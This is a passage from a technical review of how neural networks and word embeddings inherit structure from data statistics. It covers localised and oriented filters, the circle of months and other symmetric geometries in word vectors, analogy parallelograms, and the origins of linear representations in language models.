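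Overlapping local wiring makes this possible. Each cell receives connections mainly from the nearest cells in the layer below, so neighbouring cells share many inputs. Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, calculated the effect for connections whose probability follows a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$. The expected number of shared inputs for two cells a distance $d$ apart is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the covariance of their activity has the same form. Cells $\sigma$ apart share 61% as many inputs as cells at almost the same position, and cells $3\sigma$ apart share about 1% as many. The third layer therefore receives smoothly correlated activity even though the first layer produces pure noise. Without overlap, the second layer would be uncorrelated too, and the Hebbian rule would have no spatial pattern to amplify.

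MacKay and Miller, in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian rules*, worked out why an oriented pattern wins. The weights of one cell change according to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = k_1 + \sum_j (Q_{ij} + k_2)\,w_j,$$

where $Q$ is the covariance matrix of the incoming activity, and a hard limit stops each weight from growing forever. Together the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ control the final balance between positive and negative weights. Each eigenvector of the matrix $Q_{ij} + k_2$ is a pattern of weights that grows at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

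With $k_2 = 0$, the fastest-growing pattern has the same sign everywhere and an eigenvalue of 2.26. A two-lobed pattern, positive on one side and negative on the other, is second at 1.0, and a centre-surround pattern, with a positive disc inside a negative ring, is third at 0.41. Setting $k_2$ to −3, as Linsker did, lowers the uniform pattern's eigenvalue to −17.8. The two-lobed pattern now grows fastest, with its eigenvalue still at 1.0, while the centre-surround pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.66. The two-lobed pattern is an oriented filter. It has the same eigenvalue at every angle, so the random starting weights determine which angle a cell prefers.

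MacKay and Miller found qualitatively the same patterns when the density of connections was flat instead of peaked at the centre, so the exact shape of the local wiring isn't important. Without the restriction on the balance of weights, however, the uniform pattern dominates. MacKay and Miller also noted that the interesting cells depend on negative connections, which may be biologically unrealistic. But Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, reports that purely positive connections suffice when the layer below already consists of centre-surround cells.

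Davey and colleagues changed the wiring but kept the noise the same. When the width of the first set of connections varies with distance from the centre of the layer, the oriented cells in the third layer tend to point towards that centre. This is expected if the pattern is created rather than inherited from the data.

Linsker's cells are localised only because each one receives input only from nearby cells. His result doesn't explain why a unit that receives the whole image would come to respond to only a small part of it.

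### Changing only the higher-order statistics

To study localisation without local wiring, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used a fully connected network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel. They generated the images in two steps. The first step draws Gaussian values $z_i$ whose covariance depends only on the distance between positions. In one dimension it is

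$$C_{ij} = e^{-(|i-j|/\xi)^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the correlation length. Opposite edges of the image join up, so no position is special. The second step computes each pixel as

$$x_i = \frac{\mathrm{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt{2})}{Z(g)}.$$

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of every pixel at 1. When the gain $g$ is small, nearly all values fall on the almost straight middle of the curve, so the pixels stay close to Gaussian. When $g$ is large, most values end up near one of the two extremes, and the smooth variations in the Gaussian image become flat patches with sharp borders.

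The network had 100 hidden units and learned to distinguish 28-pixel-wide images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from those with a correlation length of 5.6 pixels. Each training step used new images, and the network reached an accuracy above 98%. About half of the hidden units developed localised filters, and the others developed oscillating patterns made of a few high-frequency waves.

For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance in each class. They matched the covariance of the finished pixels, which is

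$$\langle x_i x_j\rangle = \frac{\arcsin\!\big(\tfrac{g^2}{1+g^2}C_{ij}\big)}{\arcsin\!\big(\tfrac{g^2}{1+g^2}\big)},$$

and not that of the original values $z_i$. This rules out the possibility that the S-shaped curve produces localised filters merely by altering the covariance. The network classified the control images almost as well, but none of its filters were localised. All of them were sums of waves that cover the whole image.

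Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio, $\sum_i w_i^4 / (\sum_i w_i^2)^2$. It equals 1 for a filter with a single nonzero weight and 1/784 for equal weights on all 784 pixels. The ratio rose during training for the localised units and stayed near zero for every unit in the control.

### Why a covariance alone gives waves

The explanation uses a single neuron with a simplified activation function. When the learning steps are small, its weight vector changes on average as

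$$\dot{w} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{2}\big(c_2^\mu + c_4 q^\mu\big)C^\mu w + \frac{c_4}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{2}\Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes 3}.$$

Here $\mu$ numbers the two classes, $C^\mu$ is the covariance matrix of class $\mu$, and $q^\mu = w^\top C^\mu w$. The coefficients $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ depend on the activation function, the output weight and the bias, and $c_2^\mu$ also depends on the target. The last term multiplies products of three weights by the fourth-order cumulant

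$$\Delta T_{ijkl} = \langle x_i x_j x_k x_l\rangle - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}.$$

The cumulant is the part of the average product of four pixels that the covariance doesn't account for. It is zero for Gaussian data, so only the first sum remains in the control.

Since the covariance depends only on distance, its eigenvectors are waves, and multiplying by $C^\mu$ rescales each wave without mixing it with others. When learning comes to rest, each wave $\tau$ must either have zero amplitude or satisfy

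$$\lambda_\tau^1\,(c_2^1 + c_4 q^1) + \lambda_\tau^2\,(c_2^2 + c_4 q^2) = 0,$$

where $\lambda_\tau^\mu$ is its eigenvalue in class $\mu$. The two brackets are the same for all waves. A wave can therefore survive only if the ratio of its two eigenvalues has one particular value, which few waves can satisfy at once. A narrow bump needs many waves that reinforce one another in one place and cancel elsewhere, so a filter made from only a few waves spreads across the image.

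The cumulant term returns when the images are non-Gaussian. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted this term but kept the non-Gaussian images, the neuron didn't localise at any gain. They also broke the cumulant down into a sum of simple factors, much as eigenvectors break down a covariance matrix. For the sharp-edged data, each factor is localised and the factors are spread over the input space, like the learned filters. The factors and filters also change width together as the correlation length changes, although the filters are somewhat narrower. The shape of the filters therefore comes, to a good approximation, from a statistic that can be computed without training a network.

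A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, learned similar shapes on a one-dimensional version of the task. The shapes hardly changed as the permitted filter width rose from 9 to 59 pixels, so the width limit did not make them narrow.

This doesn't carry over directly to photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained to classify real images don't develop convolutional structure by themselves. Their experiment with a finite training set used 100,000 images per input pixel, or 40 million images of 400 pixels each. The localised factors appear in the cumulant only when there are enough samples to estimate it.

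### Which kind of non-Gaussian data

Only some non-Gaussian distributions produce localised filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, traced the difference to the excess kurtosis of single pixels. For a variable with mean zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and positive for many heavy-tailed ones. A pixel that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

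For one neuron that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, they derived the early course of training:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w.$$

The matrices $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the time scale, and the function $\varphi$ depends on the distribution of a single pixel. The first term smooths the weights and then applies $\varphi$ to each. When the excess kurtosis is clearly negative, $\varphi$ rises faster than linearly, so regions where the weights are already large grow faster than the rest and a bump forms. Positive excess kurtosis makes $\varphi$ rise more slowly than linearly, which favours flat or oscillating weights.

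Simulations with 30 random starts agreed with this. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for positive, and it varied very little between starts. The random start affects where the bump forms, because neither the images nor the task favours any position. In 26 of 28 runs, the equation predicted the exact position from the starting weights.

Heavy tails alone don't produce edge detectors. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the covariances, elliptical distributions lead to sinusoidal filters. These distributions have elliptical contours of equal density, like a Gaussian, but can have much heavier tails. In one test, the neuron's summed input had infinite kurtosis, and the filter was still a sine wave.

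In networks with ten hidden units and fixed output weights, filters were localised when the excess kurtosis was −0.93 and spread out when it was 3.28. Results were more mixed with trainable output weights, and some filters were wave-like even when the excess kurtosis was negative.

Whether localised filters emerge also depends on the learning method. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are least Gaussian, found localised filters at an excess kurtosis of 7.66, although the theory predicts that the neuron won't learn them at that value. Independent component analysis can do this because it can use excess kurtosis of either sign. These particular networks therefore need negative excess kurtosis to learn localised filters, but not every method does. Lufkin and colleagues haven't tested their account on natural images, and their filters aren't oriented.

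### Learning useful features from artificial images

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, asked which artificial images can replace photographs as training data. They trained a convolutional network without labels on each type of image, then used a linear probe on its features to recognise the 100 object classes of ImageNet-100, a set of real photographs. This test measured how useful the features were rather than what the filters looked like, so the results are only indirect evidence about edge detectors.

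| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 86.1 |
| Photographs of places | 76.0 |
| Four artificial sources combined | 60.7 |
| Untrained image generator with oriented filters | 58.7 |
| Noise with natural-looking spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 56.0 |
| Fractals | 44.1 |
| Overlapping random shapes ("dead leaves") | 38.3 |
| None (random weights) | 10.8 |

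Baradad and colleagues concluded that training images should be diverse and share certain structural properties with photographs. Natural-looking statistics aren't enough by themselves. Dead-leaves images have sharp edges, a power spectrum like that of photographs and non-Gaussian wavelet coefficients (responses to small filters at several scales), yet they did worst of the artificial sources in the table. The untrained generator did much better and needed no photographs, but the experimenters had chosen its filters from a bank of wavelets to imitate natural images, so its design relied on some knowledge of photographs.

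In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific criterion. They use a model of real photographs to give every image a probability, which is high for simple, sparse scenes and low for dense textures. They argue that good training images should cover this range in the same proportions as photographs do. They score the match from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (the worst possible). Gaussian noise scores 0.5, fractals 0.43, and images from a diffusion model, the best source, 0.09.

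Across nine artificial datasets, this mismatch had a rank correlation of −0.87 with later accuracy on the full ImageNet, which ranged from 20.3% for Gaussian noise to 29.2% for the diffusion images. The mismatch also predicted accuracy on held-out datasets better than older measures of similarity between image sets. However, nine datasets is a small sample, and the best sources were generators that had learned from photographs. These generators can pass on many other properties of photographs along with the right spread of probabilities.

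### Verdict

In the fully connected networks of Ingrosso and Goldt, localisation is inherited from the fourth-order cumulant of the images, and matching only the covariance doesn't produce it. Which kinds of non-Gaussian data produce localisation depends on the learner, as the contrast with independent component analysis shows. Architecture can also produce localisation without any such statistic by limiting each unit to a small region of the input, as Linsker's wiring does.

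Oriented filters can arise in two known ways. Sparse coding learns them from the oriented structure of photographs, while overlapping local connections and a constraint on the balance of weights produce them from noise. Both could contribute to the oriented filters in a trained convolutional network, which has local connections and learns from photographs with edges. Retraining the same network on phase-randomised photographs, which lack edges but keep the covariance of the originals, would show how much the filters depend on edges.

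## How word co-occurrence produces circles, curves and parallelograms

Localised image filters depend on how four pixels vary together. Much of the geometry of word vectors follows from a simpler statistic, the table of word co-occurrences. For one family of models, a formula gives the trained vectors directly from this table.

### From a table of word pairs to word vectors

Word2vec, the best-known method for making word embeddings, makes the dot product of two words' vectors large if the words often occur near each other and small if they don't. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the dot products would equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Real embeddings have only a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so they can only approximate these values, and the 2014 result leaves open which approximation they learn.

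Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a slightly simplified word2vec. They replaced the loss by its approximation for small vectors and weighted the word pairs so that very common words don't dominate. If $x$ is the dot product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$, the pair contributes

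$$\frac{P_{ij}\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\tfrac{x^2}{4}+x\right)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}=\frac{(x-M_{ij})^2}{4}-\frac{M_{ij}^2}{4}$$

to the loss. Here $M_{ij}$ is the normalized co-occurrence from the first section, the relative of PMI that stays between −2 and 2. The last term doesn't depend on the vectors, so all training can do is bring each dot product as close as possible to $M_{ij}$. With $d$ dimensions, the best vector for word $i$ is

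$$w_i=\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\big),$$

up to a rotation. The $\lambda$s are the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $M$, which must be positive, as they are in practice, and the $\phi$s are the matching eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and these numbers become the words' positions along one direction.

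If the vectors start out very small, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors one after another. A direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and initial variance $s$ takes about $\ln(\lambda/s)/\lambda$ units of time to grow to full size. If $s$ is one millionth, a direction with eigenvalue 2 takes 7.3 units and one with eigenvalue 1 takes 13.8. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as allowing fewer dimensions.

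Ordinary word2vec, trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, learned nearly the same leading directions as the simplified version. The first three corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia.

### Why the months form a circle

In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues found that the value of $M$ for two months in Wikipedia depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. January and February have about the same value as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

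A made-up table for the four seasons, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, is enough to show the consequence:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Multiplying it by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives $(0.9,0,-0.9,0)$, and multiplying it by $(0,1,0,-1)$ gives $(0,0.9,0,-0.9)$, so both vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9. Each season's coordinates are its entries in these two eigenvectors, multiplied by a common factor. Leaving out that factor, winter is at $(1,0)$, spring at $(0,1)$, summer at $(-1,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-1)$, so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

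The remaining eigenvectors are $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The first moves all four points together, so it drops out once we subtract their average. The second, with eigenvalue 0.3, raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The circle has a larger eigenvalue than this bend because neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. Other numbers in the table would give the same eigenvectors as long as the rows still shift in this way.

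The same argument works for twelve months. Let $C(a)$ be the value for two months that lie $a$ months apart, and take a wave with $n$ full cycles per year, so that $k=2\pi n/12$. In complex notation, which combines a cosine and a sine, multiplying the wave by the table gives for month $m$

$$\sum_j C(j-m)\,e^{\mathrm{i}kj}=e^{\mathrm{i}km}\sum_a C(a)\,e^{\mathrm{i}ka}.$$

The last sum is the same for every month, so the wave is only multiplied by a constant. Such waves are called Fourier modes. The cosine and sine with one cycle per year share an eigenvalue, and together they put the months on a circle.

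How round or bent the whole arrangement looks depends on how quickly $C$ falls with distance. For months, Karkada and colleagues found a good fit with an exponential. They place the year on a loop that runs from −1 to 1 and add up all the ways round it, since a mention of January near April may refer to the past January or to the next one:

$$C(\Delta x)=\sum_{n}e^{-|\Delta x+2n|/\sigma}.$$

When the points on the loop are closely spaced, the squared amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles is

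$$a_n^2=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

With a width of $\sigma=1$, the association weakens by a factor of $e$ over half a year, and the squared amplitudes are $2/(1+n^2\pi^2)$, or 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022 for the first three waves. The first wave accounts for about 3.7 times as much variance as the second (3.5 times with exactly twelve points), and its plane accounts for 59% of the total. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a clean circle. A third component adds the saddle, nicknamed the "Pringle" after the crisp.

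The diagonal of the real table, which records how often a month occurs near itself, doesn't fit the exponential. This hardly matters, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry raises all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

### Years, dates and places

Years don't wrap round, so the timeline has two ends. With an exponential $C$ the eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends determine which wavelengths fit. If $x$ runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last and the width is again 1, the first component is proportional to $\sin(2.03x)$ and the second to $\cos(3.29x)$ minus a constant. The first rises through most of the timeline, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting them against each other gives an open arch. Later components oscillate faster and bend the arch in further directions. These are the "ripples" that interpretability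 researchers had noticed in language models' representations of years and numbers.

The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with visible kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years appear alongside different words than other years do. The kinks are useful evidence because they occur where the text breaks the symmetry that the predicted curves assume.

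The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date. On the interval from −1 to 1,

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin\pi x-\tfrac12\sin2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin3\pi x-\dots\Big).$$

If each wave is a coordinate of the representation, a probe can compute this sum by weighting the coordinates and adding them. The first wave alone leaves 39% of the variance of $x$ unexplained, the first five leave 11% and the first ten leave 6%. For concepts that wrap round, Karkada and colleagues prove that the unexplained share falls at least as fast as $1/n$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a map, where $n$ is the number of components. They tested the timeline case on the vectors for 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 years at a time, and the error on those years fell at the predicted rate.

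American states don't form a regular grid, so the theory's eigenvectors have to be computed numerically. If co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states, the leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and one of them varies roughly from coast to coast. Word vectors, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B all show similar patterns.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes can read coordinates and dates from the language model Llama-2, and took this as evidence that the model learns more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026) reran their test in *World Properties without World Models* on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, using ordinary word vectors averaged over the words in each name. These averages explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death. Llama-2 explained around 90% in the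 original study, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. No representation ordered places well within a country or people well within a century.

Ambiguous names also explain some of the gap. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep two people called John Smith separate, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. Much of what the probes find therefore comes from co-occurrence. Because the ordering within countries is poor, a high score should not be taken as proof of a detailed map, in word vectors or in language models.

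### Comparing the prediction with a language model

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the representation of the last token. The representations of months formed the predicted circle, and those of years formed the predicted curve.

The model also added patterns unrelated to time or place. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, and years that end in the same digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar representations. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers left this component out of the comparison. The tokenizer plausibly produces both patterns, which coexist with the temporal and geographic ones.

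*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests why word co-occurrence counts should matter in a transformer. Attention averaged over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Words that often appear together in the text therefore tend to exchange information inside the model, which changes their representations from layer to layer.

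### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues took the table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set $M$ to zero for every pair of months, the value it would have if months occurred near each other only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the deleted values.

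The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,[1+g(t-t_i)],$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

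$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)],$$

with $K(\Delta)$ the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the distance between their seasons. So translation symmetry, an assumption in the earlier derivation, follows here from a hidden variable that affects many words at once.

The number of seasonal words explains why the circle is so robust. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to this number, $N$, and so do the gaps between the eigenvalues of different waves. The deletion changes 12 × 12 = 144 entries, none by more than 2, so the matrix of changes can't stretch any vector by a factor of more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. How far an eigenvector can turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely move.

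The circle remains partly because the embedding has a limited number of dimensions. Vectors whose dot products matched the altered table exactly would reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the vocabulary as a whole, and these fill in the deleted block.

In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. The researchers had used the calendar order to pick the seasonal words, so this test shows that such words are enough to produce the circle, but not how common they are in text. The experiment with the full vocabulary did not require picking words this way.

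The circle is better attributed to the seasonal part of the whole co-occurrence table, since the circle doesn't need the 12 × 12 table of month pairs. To remove the circle, an experimenter would have to remove the seasonal pattern from the co-occurrences of thousands of words.

### Chords and stars

Moving along a calendar is only one kind of symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument in October 2026 to any finite group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and to continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere. If a transformation $g$ of the words leaves the table unchanged,

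$$M_{g\cdot x,\,g\cdot y}=M_{x,y},$$

then the group's own basic patterns, its irreducible representations, supply the coordinates of the word vectors. For the calendar these patterns are the waves from before. In a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words, distance in the year explained 87% of the variance in the months' table, and the typical step from one month to the next round the learned circle was 31 degrees, where a perfect circle has 30.

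The second case is musical chords. Moving a chord up or down in pitch, or mirroring it so that major becomes minor, turns any of the 24 major and minor triads into any other. In 371 chorales by Bach, a co-occurrence table with the same value for all chord pairs related by these changes has 19 free numbers instead of 300 and still explains 82% of the variance in how chords occur together. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords. These rings appear in the main plane of the chord vectors, ordered by the circle of fifths, where each chord is seven semitones above the one before. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the similarity was 0.91.

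The third case differs in its text as well as its symmetry. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, their word vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three simplest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary faster across the sphere. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of seven language models, including Mistral Large 2, whose sphere matched the real sky with an average cosine of 0.92.

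Storan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in plain co-occurrence counts. In four old star-gazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, the word vectors matched the sky at 0.55, against 0.22 with the names shuffled. The Wikipedia extract is 130 times longer, but its co-occurrences had no detectable relation to positions in the sky, probably because names such as "Orion" mostly occur there in other contexts. This is evidence for inheritance, since the co-occurrence table has the pattern only where writers describe the sky by position. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books by testing for a relation between co-occurrence and angle, and about one book in 24 would pass that test by luck. The guides' match was weaker than Mistral's, which they attribute to the small amount of text. In their simulations, 32 to 64 times as many counts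 would bring it up to Mistral's level.

### Parallelograms

The parallelogram of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" also follows from co-occurrence. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive it in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* from attributes with two values, such as male or female and royal or not. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words a word appears with, so the ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ is a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, the factor for attribute $k$ is $1+s_k$ if the two words agree on it and $1-s_k$ if they differ. The full table of ratios is then a Kronecker product, a large matrix built by multiplying small ones together, and its eigenvectors follow from those of the small ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each attribute contributes exactly one direction to the word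 vectors. Changing "man" to "woman" flips the same coordinate as changing "king" to "queen", so the four words form a perfect parallelogram. Without the logarithm, this holds only approximately, when all the $s_k$ are small and similar and the embedding has few dimensions, because later eigenvectors mix several attributes. As with the months, the parallelograms remain when one removes the co-occurrences of the pairs themselves, such as "king" with "queen". With $d$ attributes, this removal changes the matrix by about $2^{d/2}$, while the eigenvalues are of order $2^d$. Real words fit the model less neatly, since "bank" has several meanings and some attributes apply only within a category. Nava and Wyart study such nested categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

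### How much of this is inherited

All these derivations start from $M$, but the data don't single out $M$ as the table to use. The same counts also give PMI, or PMI with its negative values replaced by zero. In their 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues compared these options on a standard set of analogies, using 10,000 words and 200 dimensions each time:

| Method | Analogies solved (%) |
|---|---|
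| Word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1 |
| Leading eigenvectors of $M$, no training | 66.3 |
| Best fit to PMI with negatives set to zero | 50.6 |
| Best fit to PMI | 8.4 |

PMI gives perfect parallelograms in the model of Korchinski and colleagues, but it does badly on real text, where many pairs of words almost never appear together. These pairs have hugely negative PMI values, and a fit that minimizes squared error uses most of its dimensions to fit them. So the counts contain the parallelograms, but the loss used in learning determines whether they appear in the vectors.

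The weighting in the loss also affects the order of learning. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-word prediction model in which concepts also correspond to the principal components of a table computed from the training text. The model learns them one by one with a plain squared loss, but learns them all at the same time with a suitably weighted loss. The two losses therefore produce different representations of the same text if training stops early.

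The order of the months around their circle comes from the co-occurrence counts, but the loop's exact shape also depends on the starting weights. Standard word2vec has two vectors for each word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. Stretching all the central-word vectors along some direction and shrinking the neighbour vectors to match leaves every dot product, and so the loss, unchanged. An ellipse of months would therefore fit the text as well as a circle. Karkada and colleagues get a circle because they start the neighbour vectors as a rotated copy of the central-word vectors, and gradient descent preserves that relationship.

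The two sets of vectors also make sizes harder to predict. About half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative, and the word vectors reflect their absolute values. As a result, the theory usually gets the overall scale wrong, although it predicts the wavelengths and relative amplitudes well.

The theorems don't apply to language models, so the case for inheritance there rests on their resemblance to word vectors. Word vectors and Gemma differ in architecture and objective but show the same circle, as the inheritance account predicts when the training text has similar statistics. However, the ablation altered a co-occurrence table for word vectors, not the text that a language model learns from, so an equivalent experiment on language models is still missing. Language models could also maintain the circle partly because it is useful for tasks such as working out which month comes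 five months after November.

Co-occurrence alone can't explain how a language model places "May" on the circle of months. The word is both a month and a common verb, and a word embedding has only one vector for both. That vector lies off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. When they gave Gemma the bare names of the months, "May" was out of place in every layer. With the words "The month of the year is" in front, it moved towards its proper position over successive layers. The co-occurrence counts are the same in both cases, and a fixed table of word pairs can't give one word two positions. The circle itself may well come from co-occurrence, but the model uses the rest of the sentence to place "May" on it.

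## Why concepts become straight directions

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea behind the parallelograms of word vectors to language models and to concepts of many kinds, such as truth, sentiment or the language of a text. Roughly, it holds that a network represents a concept as a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses, and researchers use the name for at least three separate claims:

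- Probing: a linear probe can read the concept from the representation.
- Steering: adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the representation changes the concept in the model's output.
- Parallelism: all pairs that differ only in the concept have difference vectors that point the same way.

Suppose a network places a red circle at (0, 0), a red square at (1, 2), a blue circle at (0, 2) and a blue square at (1, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate separates squares from circles perfectly. But the step from circle to square is (1, 2) for red shapes and (1, −2) for blue ones. The cosine of the angle between these steps is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while parallel steps would give 1. A successful probe therefore doesn't imply that the steps are parallel, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also stresses.

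Steering depends on what the rest of the network does with the changed representation. In the last layer this is easy to calculate. A language model turns a context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, the embedding, and has another vector $g(y)$, the unembedding, for each possible next token $y$. The softmax function converts their dot products into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big).$$

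Adding a vector $v$ to $f(x)$ changes this log ratio by $v\cdot(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king}))$. If the unembedding differences are parallel across all female–male pairs, one $v$ raises the odds of the female word in every pair, so steering is possible in the last layer.

Language models almost certainly do not represent every feature as a straight direction, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The months of the year, which form a circle, are a familiar exception. But many concepts are close enough to straight directions that the pattern needs an explanation.

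### Text generated by hidden concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simplified model of text. Hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", determine the next word, and each word corresponds to exactly one combination of their values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The context affects the probabilities of the next word only through the concepts it fixes.

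These premises concern the data. About learning, Jiang and colleagues assume the softmax formula and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. They give each context and each word its own freely adjustable vector, so their analysis leaves out the inner layers of a transformer.

Their first theorem needs a further premise, the log-odds condition. In every context $d$ that leaves concept $i$ open, the model must give the same odds between the two members of every word pair, equal to the overall odds of the concept:

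$$f(d)\cdot\big(g(c_{i\to1})-g(c_{i\to0})\big)=\ln\frac{p(C_i=1)}{p(C_i=0)}.$$

Here $c_{i\to1}$ and $c_{i\to0}$ are two words that differ only in concept $i$. The right-hand side is the same for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man", so the two pairs' difference vectors have the same dot product with every such $f(d)$. The difference vectors are therefore equal within the space that these embeddings span.

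The condition holds if the concepts are independent in the text and the model has learned the probabilities correctly, so this part of the argument depends mostly on the data. But the theorem proves less than it seems to, because if both genders are equally common, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the part of each difference vector that the theorem covers. It also leaves out any direction used only in contexts that fix the gender, such as "My sister is a". Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent for real language.

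### What gradient descent adds

A context that fixes the gender gives some words a probability of exactly zero. The softmax never reaches zero, so the loss can always fall a little further if the vectors grow. Let $\Delta$ be the difference vector of one word pair, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the embeddings of contexts that fix the concept to "yes" and to "no". Jiang and colleagues study this part of the problem separately, with the loss

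$$e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}.$$

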